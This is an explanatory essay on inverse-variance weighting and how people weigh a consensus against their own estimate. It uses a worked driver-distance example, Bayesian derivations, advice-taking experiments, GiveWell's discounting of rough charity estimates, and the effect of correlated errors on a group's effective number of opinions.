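# Weighing a consensus against one's own evidence: inverse-variance weighting and how people use others' opinions

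## What is being combined when a person weighs others' opinions against their own evidence?

A person who has made a judgement and then learns that other people judge differently must decide how far to move towards them. When everyone estimates the same number and their errors are independent and have no systematic bias, statistics offers an exact answer, which is to average the estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. This method is called inverse-variance weighting, and the variance measures how far such estimates tend to fall from the truth. Psychologists have measured how far people do move, and philosophers have argued over how far they ought to move when the others seem no better placed to judge than they are.

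Suppose a driver estimates the distance to a town at 100 kilometres. Her estimates of such distances have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 kilometres, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. Four friends, each exactly as good at this as she is, make their own estimates without conferring. They average 130, and an average of four such estimates has an SD of 10. Inverse-variance weighting puts her at 124, which gives all five estimates equal weight, rather than ignoring her friends' estimates by staying at 100 or her own by adopting 130.

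### Truth, bias and random error

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, describes a judgement about a quantity as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error, a view he credits to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. If the town is really 120 kilometres away, the driver's estimate of 100 is 20 too low. If she habitually underestimates distances by 5, that is her bias, and the other 15 is random error. The random error comes from whatever half-remembered road signs and slow traffic shaped this guess, and it would have been different for another town. She can't separate the bias from the random error because she knows only her estimate.

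Averaging opinions partly cancels random errors that point in different directions, but a bias that everybody shares stays the same size however many people are included. Yaniv therefore expects an average of many opinions to settle on the truth only if the bias is zero or fairly small. In the example, the driver and her friends are all "unbiased", meaning that their errors average to zero over many questions, though they will still be wrong by some amount on any one question.

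The variance of an unbiased estimate is its expected squared distance from the truth, and the SD is the square root of the variance. The driver's variance is 400, and that of her friends' average is 100. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay in favour of heavy deference to other people's judgement, calls the SD the expected error of a guess. That is close enough for most purposes, although under the bell curve described below the average miss is only about four-fifths of the SD, or 16 kilometres for the driver. Inverse-variance weighting uses precision, which is one divided by the variance. The driver's precision is 0.0025 and that of her friends' average is 0.01, so their average has four times her precision but half her SD.

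The example also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, a bell curve on which small errors are common and very large ones rare. About 68% of errors fall within one SD of zero and about 95% within two. The driver's estimate is therefore within 20 kilometres of the truth about two times in three, and her friends' average is that close about nineteen times in twenty.

The error of an average is the SD of a single guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Lewis uses this rule to explain why crowds guess well, and it gives the friends' SD of 10. Averaging four guesses halves the error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Each added guess helps less than the one before, and halving the friends' error again would take sixteen people instead of four.

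All of this depends on people's errors being independent. Two people's errors are independent if knowing how far one of them missed gives no clue to how far the other did. Their estimates can still be similar, and will be if both people are good at estimating, because they are estimating the same quantity. Error correlation measures how far two people's errors tend to go the same way, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that are identical up to scale. If all four friends had copied their figure from one misprinted map, the correlation between their errors would be 1 and their average would have an SD of 20, the same as a single guess. In the example, every correlation is 0, including the one between the driver's error and her friends' errors.

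### Other people as instruments

The driver can justify including her friends' opinions in a calculation by treating her friends as measuring instruments. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (White, 2009) describes this as using a person's beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. Lewis reasons the same way. A scientist with a poor thermometer takes several readings and averages them, and human brains are also instruments, often poor ones, that can measure the same thing repeatedly.

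Bayesian statistics treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. The driver's belief before she hears her friends is her prior. It is centred on 100, with about a 68% chance that the true distance is between 80 and 120. (This assumes she favoured no particular distance before she considered her own evidence.) The friends' average of 130 is new data. The likelihood is how probable that average would be for each possible true distance, and it peaks at 130. If the true distance were 110, an average of 130 would be only about a seventh as probable as if it were 130, since the friends' average would be off by two SDs. Her belief after hearing them is the posterior. She gets it by multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every possible distance and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

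She would get the same posterior if she started from the friends' 130 and treated her own 100 as the new evidence, because the calculation doesn't depend on which estimate is hers. White asks whether people should regard themselves and others this way, as a third party would regard two thermometers. If they should, it seems that no one can reasonably trust their own conviction over another person's without some prior reason to think themselves more reliable. White finds difficulties in the question and suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that the predicament may not be as bad as it looks.

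A thermometer gives a reading without reasons, but Lewis describes opinions as very compressed summaries of the considerations behind them. He therefore warns against counting one's own reasons twice. The driver knows her reasons in detail, such as the signs she remembers and the time the trip took last year, but she knows nothing of the reasons behind the 130. Because her own reasons still seem good to her, she may be tempted to work out the average and then move it back towards 100. That would count her reasons twice, because they already produced the 100 that went into the average.

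### Evidence and pressure

People also agree with others for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. The standard terms come from *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). Informational influence is an influence to accept what another person says "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to conform to another's positive expectations, meaning those that bring warmth when met and alienation when not. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person may say what the group says without believing it, or may accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree with the opponent.

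Deutsch and Gerard built on the psychologist Solomon Asch's line-judging experiment. One real participant sits among confederates of the experimenter. Everyone says aloud which of three lines matches a given line. The task is easy, but on 12 of 18 rounds the confederates all give the same plainly wrong answer. The participant has both an informational reason to go along, because several people who can see the same lines agree, and a social one, because those people might ridicule a dissenter face to face.

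To separate these, Deutsch and Gerard changed the audience but kept the information the same. In one version, partitions separated the participants, who answered by pressing a button and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. The experimenters meant them to believe that their answers were anonymous, though many did not understand this. Another version kept the partitions and promised theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors. The prize gave participants a reason to feel obligated to their group without changing how well they could see.

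In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026), participants played an assistant physician who sees one symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI colleagues. Each piece of information has a stated accuracy, so each has a correct weight. The paper defines normative influence as any extra weight a participant gives to one kind of source over an equally accurate one. This definition is convenient but broad, because someone who misjudges how much a diagnosis is worth may give it extra weight without caring about anyone's approval.

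Social motives do not always push people towards agreement. Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, give reciprocity as an example of a norm that can change a person's mind. *Individuals Adjust Their Degree of Advice Taking to Impress Others* (2026) concerns people in simulated job interviews, who might follow advice to seem warm or reject it to seem competent.

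The driver's estimate of 124 is an answer to the informational question only. She could say "130" over dinner to keep the peace without having learned anything more about the road.

### Two beliefs in one head

After hearing her friends, the driver has two numbers. Her own estimate is still 100, because that is what her private evidence alone supports. Her all-things-considered belief, which also takes her friends' opinions into account, is 124. She should plan her fuel around 124, but when someone else asks what she thinks, it is often more useful to report 100.

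A case from *In defence of epistemic modesty* shows why. Adam gives a statement a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice gives it 0.4. Beatrice then moves to the midpoint and reports 0.6. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, averages it with Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.6 and gets 0.6. If Beatrice had reported her original 0.4, he would have got 0.53. His answer contains, in Lewis's phrase, "one-and-a-half helpings of Adam's credence" (a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability). The driver could cause the same error. If she tells the next person 124 instead of 100, and that person averages her figure equally with her four friends' estimates, the result is 128.8 instead of 124, because the friends' views are counted both directly and through her.

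*Independent impression* (2022), an encyclopedia entry from the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a blog commenter named Rolf Nelson complained in 2008 that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they had factored in everyone else's. "Independent impression" was one of several terms then proposed. The economist Robin Hanson saw value in distinguishing such opinions but pointed out that the boundary is blurred, since something a person recently looked up in an encyclopedia could count as their own impression or as a belief taken from others. The driver has a similar problem, because someone else measured the distances on the road signs she remembers. For the arithmetic, where the line falls matters less than whether her friends' estimates rely on the same source as hers. If they do, their errors and hers are correlated.

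A person's own estimate can also include corrections to their first guess. One commenter on Lewis's essay distinguishes a person's first model of a question from the "private signal" they reach after allowing for the model's flaws and for how similar cases have turned out. If the driver knows that she tends to underestimate, she can correct for it before anyone else speaks, and the corrected figure is still her own estimate.

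### Measuring how far people move

Experimenters need to see both a person's own estimate and the advice, so they usually use the judge-adviser design, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The participant, called the judge, gives an estimate, sees estimates from one or more advisers, and then gives a final answer. In Yaniv's version, students dated fifteen historical events from the last 300 years. One question asked when the Suez Canal opened. On the second pass, the screen might show a student's earlier answer, 1905, beside "the best estimate of advisor K", 1830, with a blank for the final answer. The computer drew each adviser's figure at random from 50 real answers given by other people. Students never saw the correct dates, but they had a reason to use the advice well because they earned a small bonus for every final answer with a smaller than average error.

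The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it outright scores 1. If the driver first estimates 100, hears 130 and revises her estimate to 106, her weight of advice is 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2. Revising to 115 would give 0.5, and revising to 124 would give 0.8. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) point out in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* that the formula implies that the final estimate is a weighted average of the first estimate and the advice. An experimenter can therefore compare a person's behaviour directly with the statistical rule.

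The measure works when the final answer lies between the first estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95% of the cases in Yaniv's first study. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative score, and one who overshoots it gets a score above 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, a small shift changes the score a lot. With advice of 102, for example, a shift of one kilometre gives the driver a weight of 0.5.

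Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) note in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that advice can come from a group as well as from one person. Studies that use group advice closely match the driver's situation. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* (2025), participants rated the trustworthiness of faces from 0 to 100 and then saw as advice the average rating of 199 earlier participants, without being told where it came from. In a parallel task, they estimated the ages of the same faces. The statistical rule fits the age task much better because a face has a true age, so an estimate of it has an error, whereas it is hard to say what the true value of a trustworthiness rating would be.

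Rader, Larrick and Soll (2017), in *Advice as a form of social influence*, treat the design as a test of how well people fulfil informational motives. Its usual form suits that purpose because the judge never meets the advisers. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, go further and use artificial advisers to exclude normative influence, trust and guesses about the adviser's intentions. Participants judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, see an artificial agent's judgement and its confidence, and then decide again. The study uses the same ratio but calls it "influence".

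Asking people for a first estimate makes it easy to measure how much they change their minds after hearing someone else's opinion, but committing to a number may itself affect how far they move. In ordinary life, people often hear an opinion before they have settled on a number of their own. *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2026) examines whether stating an estimate first affects how much people change their minds.

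The right weight to give advice depends on how reliable it is compared with one's own opinion. A weight of 0.5 is right for a judge with one equally good and independent adviser, but it would be too low in the driver's case. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which means giving another's opinion less weight than its relative reliability warrants. Different patterns of behavior can also produce the same average weight. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a choice between declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopt it and seven who ignore it.

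## Why should each estimate be weighted by the inverse of its variance?

The driver gets 124 kilometres by giving her own estimate a weight of 0.2 and her friends' average a weight of 0.8. She can derive those weights by finding the weighted average with the smallest variance, by finding the distance that would make both estimates most probable, or by updating her beliefs with Bayes' rule. Only the first method works without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

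### The average with the smallest variance

Suppose the driver puts a weight of w on her own estimate and 1 − w on her friends' average. Both estimates are unbiased, so each has an expected value equal to the true distance, θ. Their weighted average has an expected value of wθ + (1 − w)θ, which is θ for every w, so she only has to choose the w that makes the variance as small as possible.

Multiplying an error by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add up. The variance of the mixture is therefore:

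w² × 400 + (1 − w)² × 100

If she ignores her friends (w = 1), this is 400. If she adopts their figure (w = 0), it is 100. An even split between 100 and 130 gives 125, which is worse than dropping her own estimate altogether. To find the best weight, she sets the slope of the expression to zero:

2w × 400 − 2(1 − w) × 100 = 0, so w = 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2

The weighted average is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 130 = 124 kilometres. Its variance is 16 + 64 = 80, so its SD is about 8.9 kilometres.

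Mandap (2026), in *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index*, goes through the same steps to combine an app's star ratings with the text of its reviews. For any two variances σ₁² and σ₂², the best weight on the first estimate is:

w = σ₂² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The slope also shows why the weights depend on the variance rather than the SD. Adding a little weight to an estimate raises the variance of the mixture at a rate proportional to the estimate's current weight times its variance. If that product is larger for one estimate than for the other, the driver can lower the variance of the mixture by shifting some weight away from that estimate. The variance is lowest when the products are equal, as they are at 0.2 × 400 and 0.8 × 100, so the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances. Weights inversely proportional to the SDs would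 be one-third and two-thirds, which would give her an estimate of 120 with a variance of about 89.

Small mistakes in the weights barely increase the SD of her combined estimate. Its variance is 80 + 500(w − 0.2)², where w is the weight on her own estimate, so a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 raises the SD only from 8.9 to 9.2. Large mistakes increase it much more. If she moved just a fifth of the way to her friends' estimate, to 106, the SD would be 16.1, and she would lose most of the accuracy she could have gained from them.

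This derivation assumes unbiased estimates, independent errors and known, finite variances, but the errors don't have to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It shows only that inverse-variance weighting has the lowest variance of any unbiased weighted average. Statisticians call this estimator the best linear unbiased estimator. An unbiased estimator that isn't a weighted average might still have a lower variance. Mandap shows that this can't happen when the errors are normal, because the inverse-variance weighted average then reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator.

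### The distance that makes both estimates most probable

The driver could instead ask how probable the figures 100 and 130 would be for each possible true distance, and choose the distance that makes them most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it requires her to know the shape of the errors. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an estimate x with variance σ² is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)² ÷ 2σ²). Because the errors are independent, she can multiply the probabilities of the two estimates, which means adding their logarithms:

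log likelihood = −(100 − θ)² ÷ 800 − (130 − θ)² ÷ 200 + a constant

Setting the slope to zero gives:

(100 − θ) ÷ 400 + (130 − θ) ÷ 100 = 0, so θ = 1.55 ÷ 0.0125 = 124

If the town is 124 kilometres away, the driver's estimate is off by 1.2 of her SDs and her friends' average is off by 0.6 of its SD. The squares of those two numbers add up to 1.8, the smallest total for any distance. The total is 2.25 at 130 kilometres and 9 at 100. The two estimates are about 1.25 times as probable if the true distance is 124 kilometres as if it is 130, and about 37 times as probable as if it is 100.

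The weights here are inverse variances only because the bell curve's exponent contains the squared error divided by the variance. The exponent of a Laplace curve, which has a sharp peak and long tails, contains the absolute error instead of its square. If both errors followed that curve, the likelihood would peak at exactly 130, and the driver's own estimate would not affect the answer.

*A selective review on calibration information from similar studies* (2021) derives the rule by both methods for two independent studies of the same quantity. The derivation relies on the studies being large, because the error in a large study's estimate is approximately normal even when the individual measurements are not. The driver's guess is not the average of a large sample, so she has to assume that its error is normal.

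### A belief updated by Bayes' rule

The driver now multiplies her prior, which peaks at 100 with a precision of 0.0025, by the likelihood of her friends' average, which peaks at 130 with a precision of 0.01. Multiplying two bell curves means adding their exponents, so her posterior is proportional to:

exp(−½ [0.0025(θ − 100)² + 0.01(θ − 130)²])

Multiplying out the squares turns the expression in brackets into 0.0125θ² − 3.1θ + 194. The next step is to complete the square, which means rewriting this so that θ appears only once:

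0.0125(θ − 124)² + 1.8

The 1.8 is the same for every distance, so it disappears when she rescales the probabilities to add up to one. What remains is a bell curve with its peak at 124 and a precision of 0.0125, which means a variance of 80. With a prior mean a of precision p and a new estimate b of precision q, the same algebra gives:

posterior mean = (p × a + q × b) ÷ (p + q)

posterior precision = p + q

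The Bayesian calculation gives her a probability distribution over the distance, so she can be about 95% confident that the town is between 106 and 142 kilometres away. If she needs a single number, the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, as Mandap shows.

The driver's 100 was data in the likelihood calculation, but here it is her prior. The results agree because she started from a flat prior, under which every distance is equally likely. Multiplying a likelihood by a flat prior doesn't change its shape, so the posterior peaks where the likelihood does. The posterior is a bell curve, so its peak is also its mean.

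With an informative starting prior, the answers differ. Suppose the driver also knows that towns her friends suggest for day trips are typically 90 kilometres away, with an SD of 20. Her own estimate, before anyone else speaks, would then be 95 instead of 100. After hearing her friends she would reach:

(0.0025 × 90 + 0.0025 × 100 + 0.01 × 130) ÷ 0.015 = 118.3

The SD would be 8.2. The prior enters the calculation as one more estimate with its own precision, just as if a fifth friend had said 90. (If her friends had already allowed for the same fact about day trips, she would be counting it more than once.)

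The posterior mean is the best answer on average, given what the driver believes, but it is not the best for every possible distance. Mandap works out when pulling an estimate towards a prior lowers its expected squared error for a fixed true value. Including the driver's own estimate of 100 beats using her friends' average alone only if the true distance is between 70 and 130 kilometres. Including it lowers the expected squared error from 100 to 80 if the true distance is 120, but raises it to 128 if the true distance is 140. She can't tell whether the true distance is in that range, but because her estimate has an SD of 20, it will be within 30 kilometres of the truth about 87% of the time.

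| Calculation | What it finds | What it needs besides independent errors and known variances |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest variance | The best weighted average | No bias |
| Maximum likelihood | The distance that makes the estimates most probable | No bias and normal errors |
| Bayes' rule | A full belief about the distance | No bias, normal errors and a normal or flat prior |

### More people, and people of different skill

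The argument about shifting weight applies to any number of people. Their average has the smallest variance when each person's weight times their variance comes to the same amount. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets the proof as a homework problem. If xᵢ is each person's estimate and σᵢ² its variance, then:

combined estimate = Σ(xᵢ ÷ σᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ σᵢ²)

variance of the combined estimate = 1 ÷ Σ(1 ÷ σᵢ²)

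*Social Learning in a Changing World* (2011) models people who learn from one another. It obtains these formulas as a special case of a more general formula that also covers correlated errors.

If a person hears from n others who are all as skilled as they are, everyone has the same precision. The person's own estimate is one of n + 1 equal shares, so its weight is 1/(n + 1). With an SD of 20 kilometres for each person, the results are:

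| Number of other people | Weight on own estimate | SD of the result (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

Someone whose estimate is more precise than the others' can give it more weight. If a person's precision is k times that of each of the n other people, their own estimate gets a weight of k/(k + n). Halving the SD quadruples the precision, so if the driver's SD were 10 kilometres and each friend's were still 20, her estimate would count as much as four friends' estimates. It would get a weight of 0.5, and her combined estimate would be 115 kilometres. To justify a weight of 0.9 against four friends, she would need 36 times the precision of each, which means an SD of about 3 kilometres.

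The weights depend on how reliable each estimate is, not on who holds it. The driver can therefore justify staying closer to 100 only by arguing that her variance is smaller than she assumed, that her friends' variance is larger, or that their errors are not independent.

Because precisions add, the combined estimate is more precise than any of the estimates in it. Even a poor estimate helps a little. Suppose another passenger makes a guess with an SD of 60. The correct weight for that guess is about 2%, and including it lowers the SD of the result from 8.94 to 8.85. If the driver gave all six people equal weight instead, the SD would rise to 12.5, and she would have done better to leave the passenger out.

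The driver ends up more certain, even though other people disagree with her, because inverse-variance weighting treats their opinions as independent measurements. This makes sense only if each person brings separate evidence. *Conflations of Probability Distributions* (Hill, 2008) distinguishes two reasons for combining distributions. If several experts hold the same opinion, a natural summary matches that opinion exactly, but if several laboratories independently measure the same quantity and get the same result, the summary should perhaps be narrower than any single measurement.

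The weights depend only on the ratios between the variances, but the SD of the weighted average also depends on their size. If everyone's errors are 1.5 times as large as the driver believes, 124 is still the best weighted average, but its SD is 13.4 instead of 8.9. Hill describes a related correction by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which combines measurements from many laboratories into recommended values for physical constants. In 2006 some of its data disagreed by more than their stated errors suggested. The institute multiplied the uncertainties of the conflicting data by 1.5, which brought the discrepancies within two SDs. Hill is unhappy with calling such data inconsistent, since a normal distribution gives some probability to errors of any size.

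### When the errors do not follow a bell curve

People who forecast or compare charities often have two probability distributions for the same quantity, at least one of which isn't normal. They may still want to combine them by putting the two means and variances into the inverse-variance formula. If the evidence is independent and the prior is flat, Bayes' rule combines the distributions exactly by multiplying the two curves at every point and rescaling. Hill calls the result a conflation. When both curves are normal, its mean and variance are exactly those the formula gives, but with other shapes they generally aren't.

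Hill's example uses two flat distributions, which can be treated as clues about the distance to a town. One clue puts the town between 100 and 200 kilometres away, with all distances in that range equally probable. A second, independent clue puts it between 90 and 200. Only distances from 100 to 200 fit both clues, and they are all still equally probable, so the exact posterior mean is 150. The second clue adds nothing, because the first already rules out everything below 100.

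The formula uses only the means and variances. The clues have means of 150 and 145 kilometres and variances of about 833 and 1,008, so the second clue gets a weight of 0.45 and the answer is 147.7 kilometres. That answer is slightly wrong, and the formula also understates the uncertainty, giving an SD of 21.4 kilometres when the correct figure is 28.9.

The gap can be larger. If one source makes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally probable and another does the same for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, only 2 and 4 are possible under both. The exact mean is 3, but the formula gives 3.6.

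This is consistent with the variance derivation, because Hill proves that the inverse-variance average is the best linear unbiased estimator whatever the shape of the errors, provided that they are independent and have finite variances. Normality is needed only for the further result that the average is also the maximum likelihood estimate. Someone who knows only the means and variances can therefore still use the formula as a sensible average, although someone who knows the full curves can do better by multiplying them.

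Barnes, Dytso and colleagues (2024) show in *Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* that when the noise in an observation is normal, the posterior mean is a fixed-weight average only if the prior is normal too. If the driver's friends have normal errors but her own uncertainty is lopsided, the share of the distance she should move toward their figure depends on what that figure is. A figure of 130 might deserve more weight than a figure of 70, even from the same people.

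*On Conditions for Linearity of Optimal Estimation* (Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose, 2011) shows that fixed weights can also be exact for some non-normal pairs of prior and error, but only at a particular ratio of variances. The easiest case is the driver with one equally good friend. The gap between their estimates is made up of her error and the friend's. If the two errors follow the same symmetric curve, there is no reason to blame one person for more of the gap than the other, so she should move exactly halfway, even if the curve isn't normal. This symmetry fails once one source is more reliable than the other. The paper proves that fixed weights are exact at more than one ratio of variances only when the prior and the errors are both normal, so anyone who wants fixed weights to be exact for advisers of every quality has to assume normality.

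### Using the rule to discount bold claims

*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the Bayesian version of the rule to argue against taking rough estimates at face value. It responds to donors who rank charities by the estimated good each dollar will do, however unreliable the estimate. The post compares this to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

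The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by averaging each beer's real reviews with ten imaginary ones at the site's average score, 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and one with a hundred would score 4.88. The formula is the posterior mean again, with the number of reviews in place of precision and a prior worth ten reviews.

A charity estimate has no count of reviews, so GiveWell used variances. The prior is a normal distribution for how much good a donation does, based on everything else the donor knows. The estimate's error is also normally distributed. In the post's example, the prior has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and someone estimates a charity's value at 10. If the estimate's error has an SD of 0.5, the adjusted value is 8. It falls to 5 with an error SD of 1, and to about 0.1 with an error SD of 10.

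GiveWell then considers claims whose error grows with their size. If a claim of X has an error SD of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and falls from there, so a claim of 100 should get less weight than a claim of 10 and has a lower adjusted value. The post applies this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens unimaginable harm if refused. The larger the threat, the lower the adjusted value of paying.

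This result depends heavily on how quickly the error grows. Commenting on GiveWell's follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow in proportion to the claim and suggested that it might, for example, grow with the claim's square root. The adjusted value would then be X ÷ (X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1. GiveWell replied that with proportional growth, the chance that the true value is zero or less is the same for every claim, which seemed right for back-of-the-envelope figures. Algebra can't settle this, because it is a judgement about how people make rough estimates.

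The follow-up post also shows how additional estimates change the result. Suppose K independent estimates all come to X, each with an error SD of X. Together they have an error SD of X ÷ √K, and the adjusted value is K × X ÷ (K + X²). When X is 10, one estimate gives an adjusted value of about 0.1, four give 0.38, and a hundred give 5. GiveWell used this to defend checking a charity from many angles instead of refining a single calculation. The formula assumes the estimates are independent, though, and GiveWell warned that formal estimates of the same charity tend to share data and assumptions.

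Carl Shulman, another commenter on the follow-up post, objected to the normal prior. It gives a charity a chance of one in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations above the mean. A person who held it could never accept that any charity was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, because any evidence would seem more likely to be a mistake or a hoax. Yet smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution do seem to have been that much better than ordinary projects. GiveWell conceded that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and proposed a log-normal one, which applies the same formula to the logarithm of the value. Ord thought that even this made very good projects too improbable. A log-normal prior also rules out charities that do harm.

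Shulman's objection is the strongest of these, because the discount on an extreme claim depends on the far tail of the prior, where a donor has the least experience. The objection applies less to the advice to discount rough estimates of ordinary size. The original post was also cautious about putting numbers into the formula. The size of the adjustment depends on which group of charities or actions the prior describes, and people can reasonably disagree about which group to use.

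GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, describes a less formal practice in which staff adjust individual inputs towards what they consider plausible, without formally updating a prior distribution. They argue that full distributions would take a lot of time to specify and would still be subjective.

Deworming received one of the largest adjustments. A trial in Kenya found that treating children for worms raised their income as adults by about 10%. Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that GiveWell's prior for the effect was about 1%, and the trial raised its estimate only to about 1.4%. GiveWell calls this a 13% adjustment, because 1.4 is roughly 13% of the effect measured in the trial. But the weight on the trial was only about 0.04, since the estimate moved about 0.4 of the roughly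 9 percentage points between the prior and the trial's result. Inverse-variance weighting would give that weight if the SD of the trial's error were between four and five times the SD of the prior. Besides the formula, GiveWell used what is known about how deworming might raise incomes and a qualitative assessment of the evidence to reach its figure. Its staff think the adjustment makes their model more accurate but say they don't know, because they never observe the true effect of deworming on income.

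## How much is a consensus worth when its members share errors or stand far from one's own view?

The driver gave her friends' average a weight of 0.8 because she assumed their errors were independent and she knew how accurate everyone was. If the friends all learned the road from the same out-of-date map, their errors will tend to be in the same direction, and the four of them will tell her less than four independent people would. If they say 300 kilometres instead of 130, their answer is so far from her own estimate that she has reason to doubt the SDs she started with.

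### The effective number of opinions

Suppose n people all have unbiased estimates with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains σ² once for each person and rσ² once for each ordered pair of people, of which there are n(n − 1). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = (σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

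Independent people would need no correction in square brackets. The effective number of opinions is the number of independent people whose average would have the same variance, so it solves σ² ÷ (effective number) = (σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

If each friend's estimate has an SD of 20 kilometres and the friends' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average of four friends has a variance of 175, compared with 100 if the errors were independent. Its SD is 13.2 kilometres, and the four friends are worth about 2.3 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 4, and the SD of the average approaches 10 kilometres, the same as for the four independent friends in the original example.

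We can split each friend's error into a part that all of them share, with a variance of 100, and a private part, with a variance of 300. The shared part is a quarter of the total variance, which gives the correlation of 0.25. Averaging n friends' estimates cuts the private variance to 300/n but leaves the shared variance at 100.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits for normally distributed errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a committee of a thousand whose members' errors have a correlation of 0.1 produces an average about as precise as that of ten independent people.

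Small correlations matter most in large groups. If a hundred people make independent estimates, each with an SD of 20 kilometres, their average has an SD of 2 kilometres. A correlation of only 0.05 between their errors raises that to 4.9 kilometres, whereas it raises the SD of four friends' average only from 10 to 10.7. Winkler found in 1981, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, that the combined distribution is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". This sensitivity is a problem because a correlation of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from 0.

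The ceiling of 1/r applies to the variance of an average, and other ways of using opinions can exceed it. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a majority vote in which everyone copies a single shared answer with probability r and otherwise votes independently. Every pair of votes then has correlation r. Suppose r is 0.25 and each voter is right 60% of the time. A very large group is almost always right when its members vote independently and right 60% of the time when they copy, so it is right about 90% of the time overall. Four independent voters, the effective number when r is 0.25, would be right only 65% of the time if they settled ties with a coin toss. The effective number still gives the right variance, but it doesn't distinguish a crowd that is usually excellent and occasionally no better than one person from a crowd that is always mediocre.

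### How strongly people's errors correlate

A correlation of 0.25 is modest for professional forecasting. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) compared predictions of US national output from four major econometric models between 1971 and 1982, and found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between the models' errors. At a correlation of 0.9, four equally accurate models are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

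Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists similar figures from other fields, including 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. The 0.60 can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number because it is a correlation between forecasts, and accurate forecasts rise and fall together even when their errors are independent.

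Broomell and Budescu model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of available clues plus random noise. Two experts agree more closely when the clues are correlated, when there are more clues and both can see them all, and when they weight the clues similarly. Noise makes them agree less. A low correlation is therefore not in itself a reason to trust someone's opinion, since a friend who guesses wildly will also have errors unlike anyone else's. Friends who defer to one another will have correlated errors even if they started from different clues.

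Adding a less accurate person with different errors can improve a group's estimate more than adding a more accurate one who shares the group's errors. If the driver adds a fifth friend just like the other four, the variance of their average falls from 175 to 160. Adding an independent stranger with an SD of 40 instead, properly weighted, lowers it to 158. Broomell and Budescu credit the general point to Hogarth, who showed in 1978 that the best expert to add to a group may not be the most accurate one available.

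### Whether one's own errors are part of the pattern

The driver may be tempted to conclude that correlated errors among her friends justify staying closer to her own 100. They do if she learned the road some other way and her errors are independent of theirs. She can then treat her friends' average as one estimate with a variance of 175 and weight it against her own variance of 400:

weight on own estimate = 175 ÷ (400 + 175) = 0.30

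This puts her at 121 kilometres instead of 124. The weight on her own estimate is also 1 ÷ (1 + effective number). Even an endless crowd would count as only four independent people, so she would still give her own estimate a weight of 0.20.

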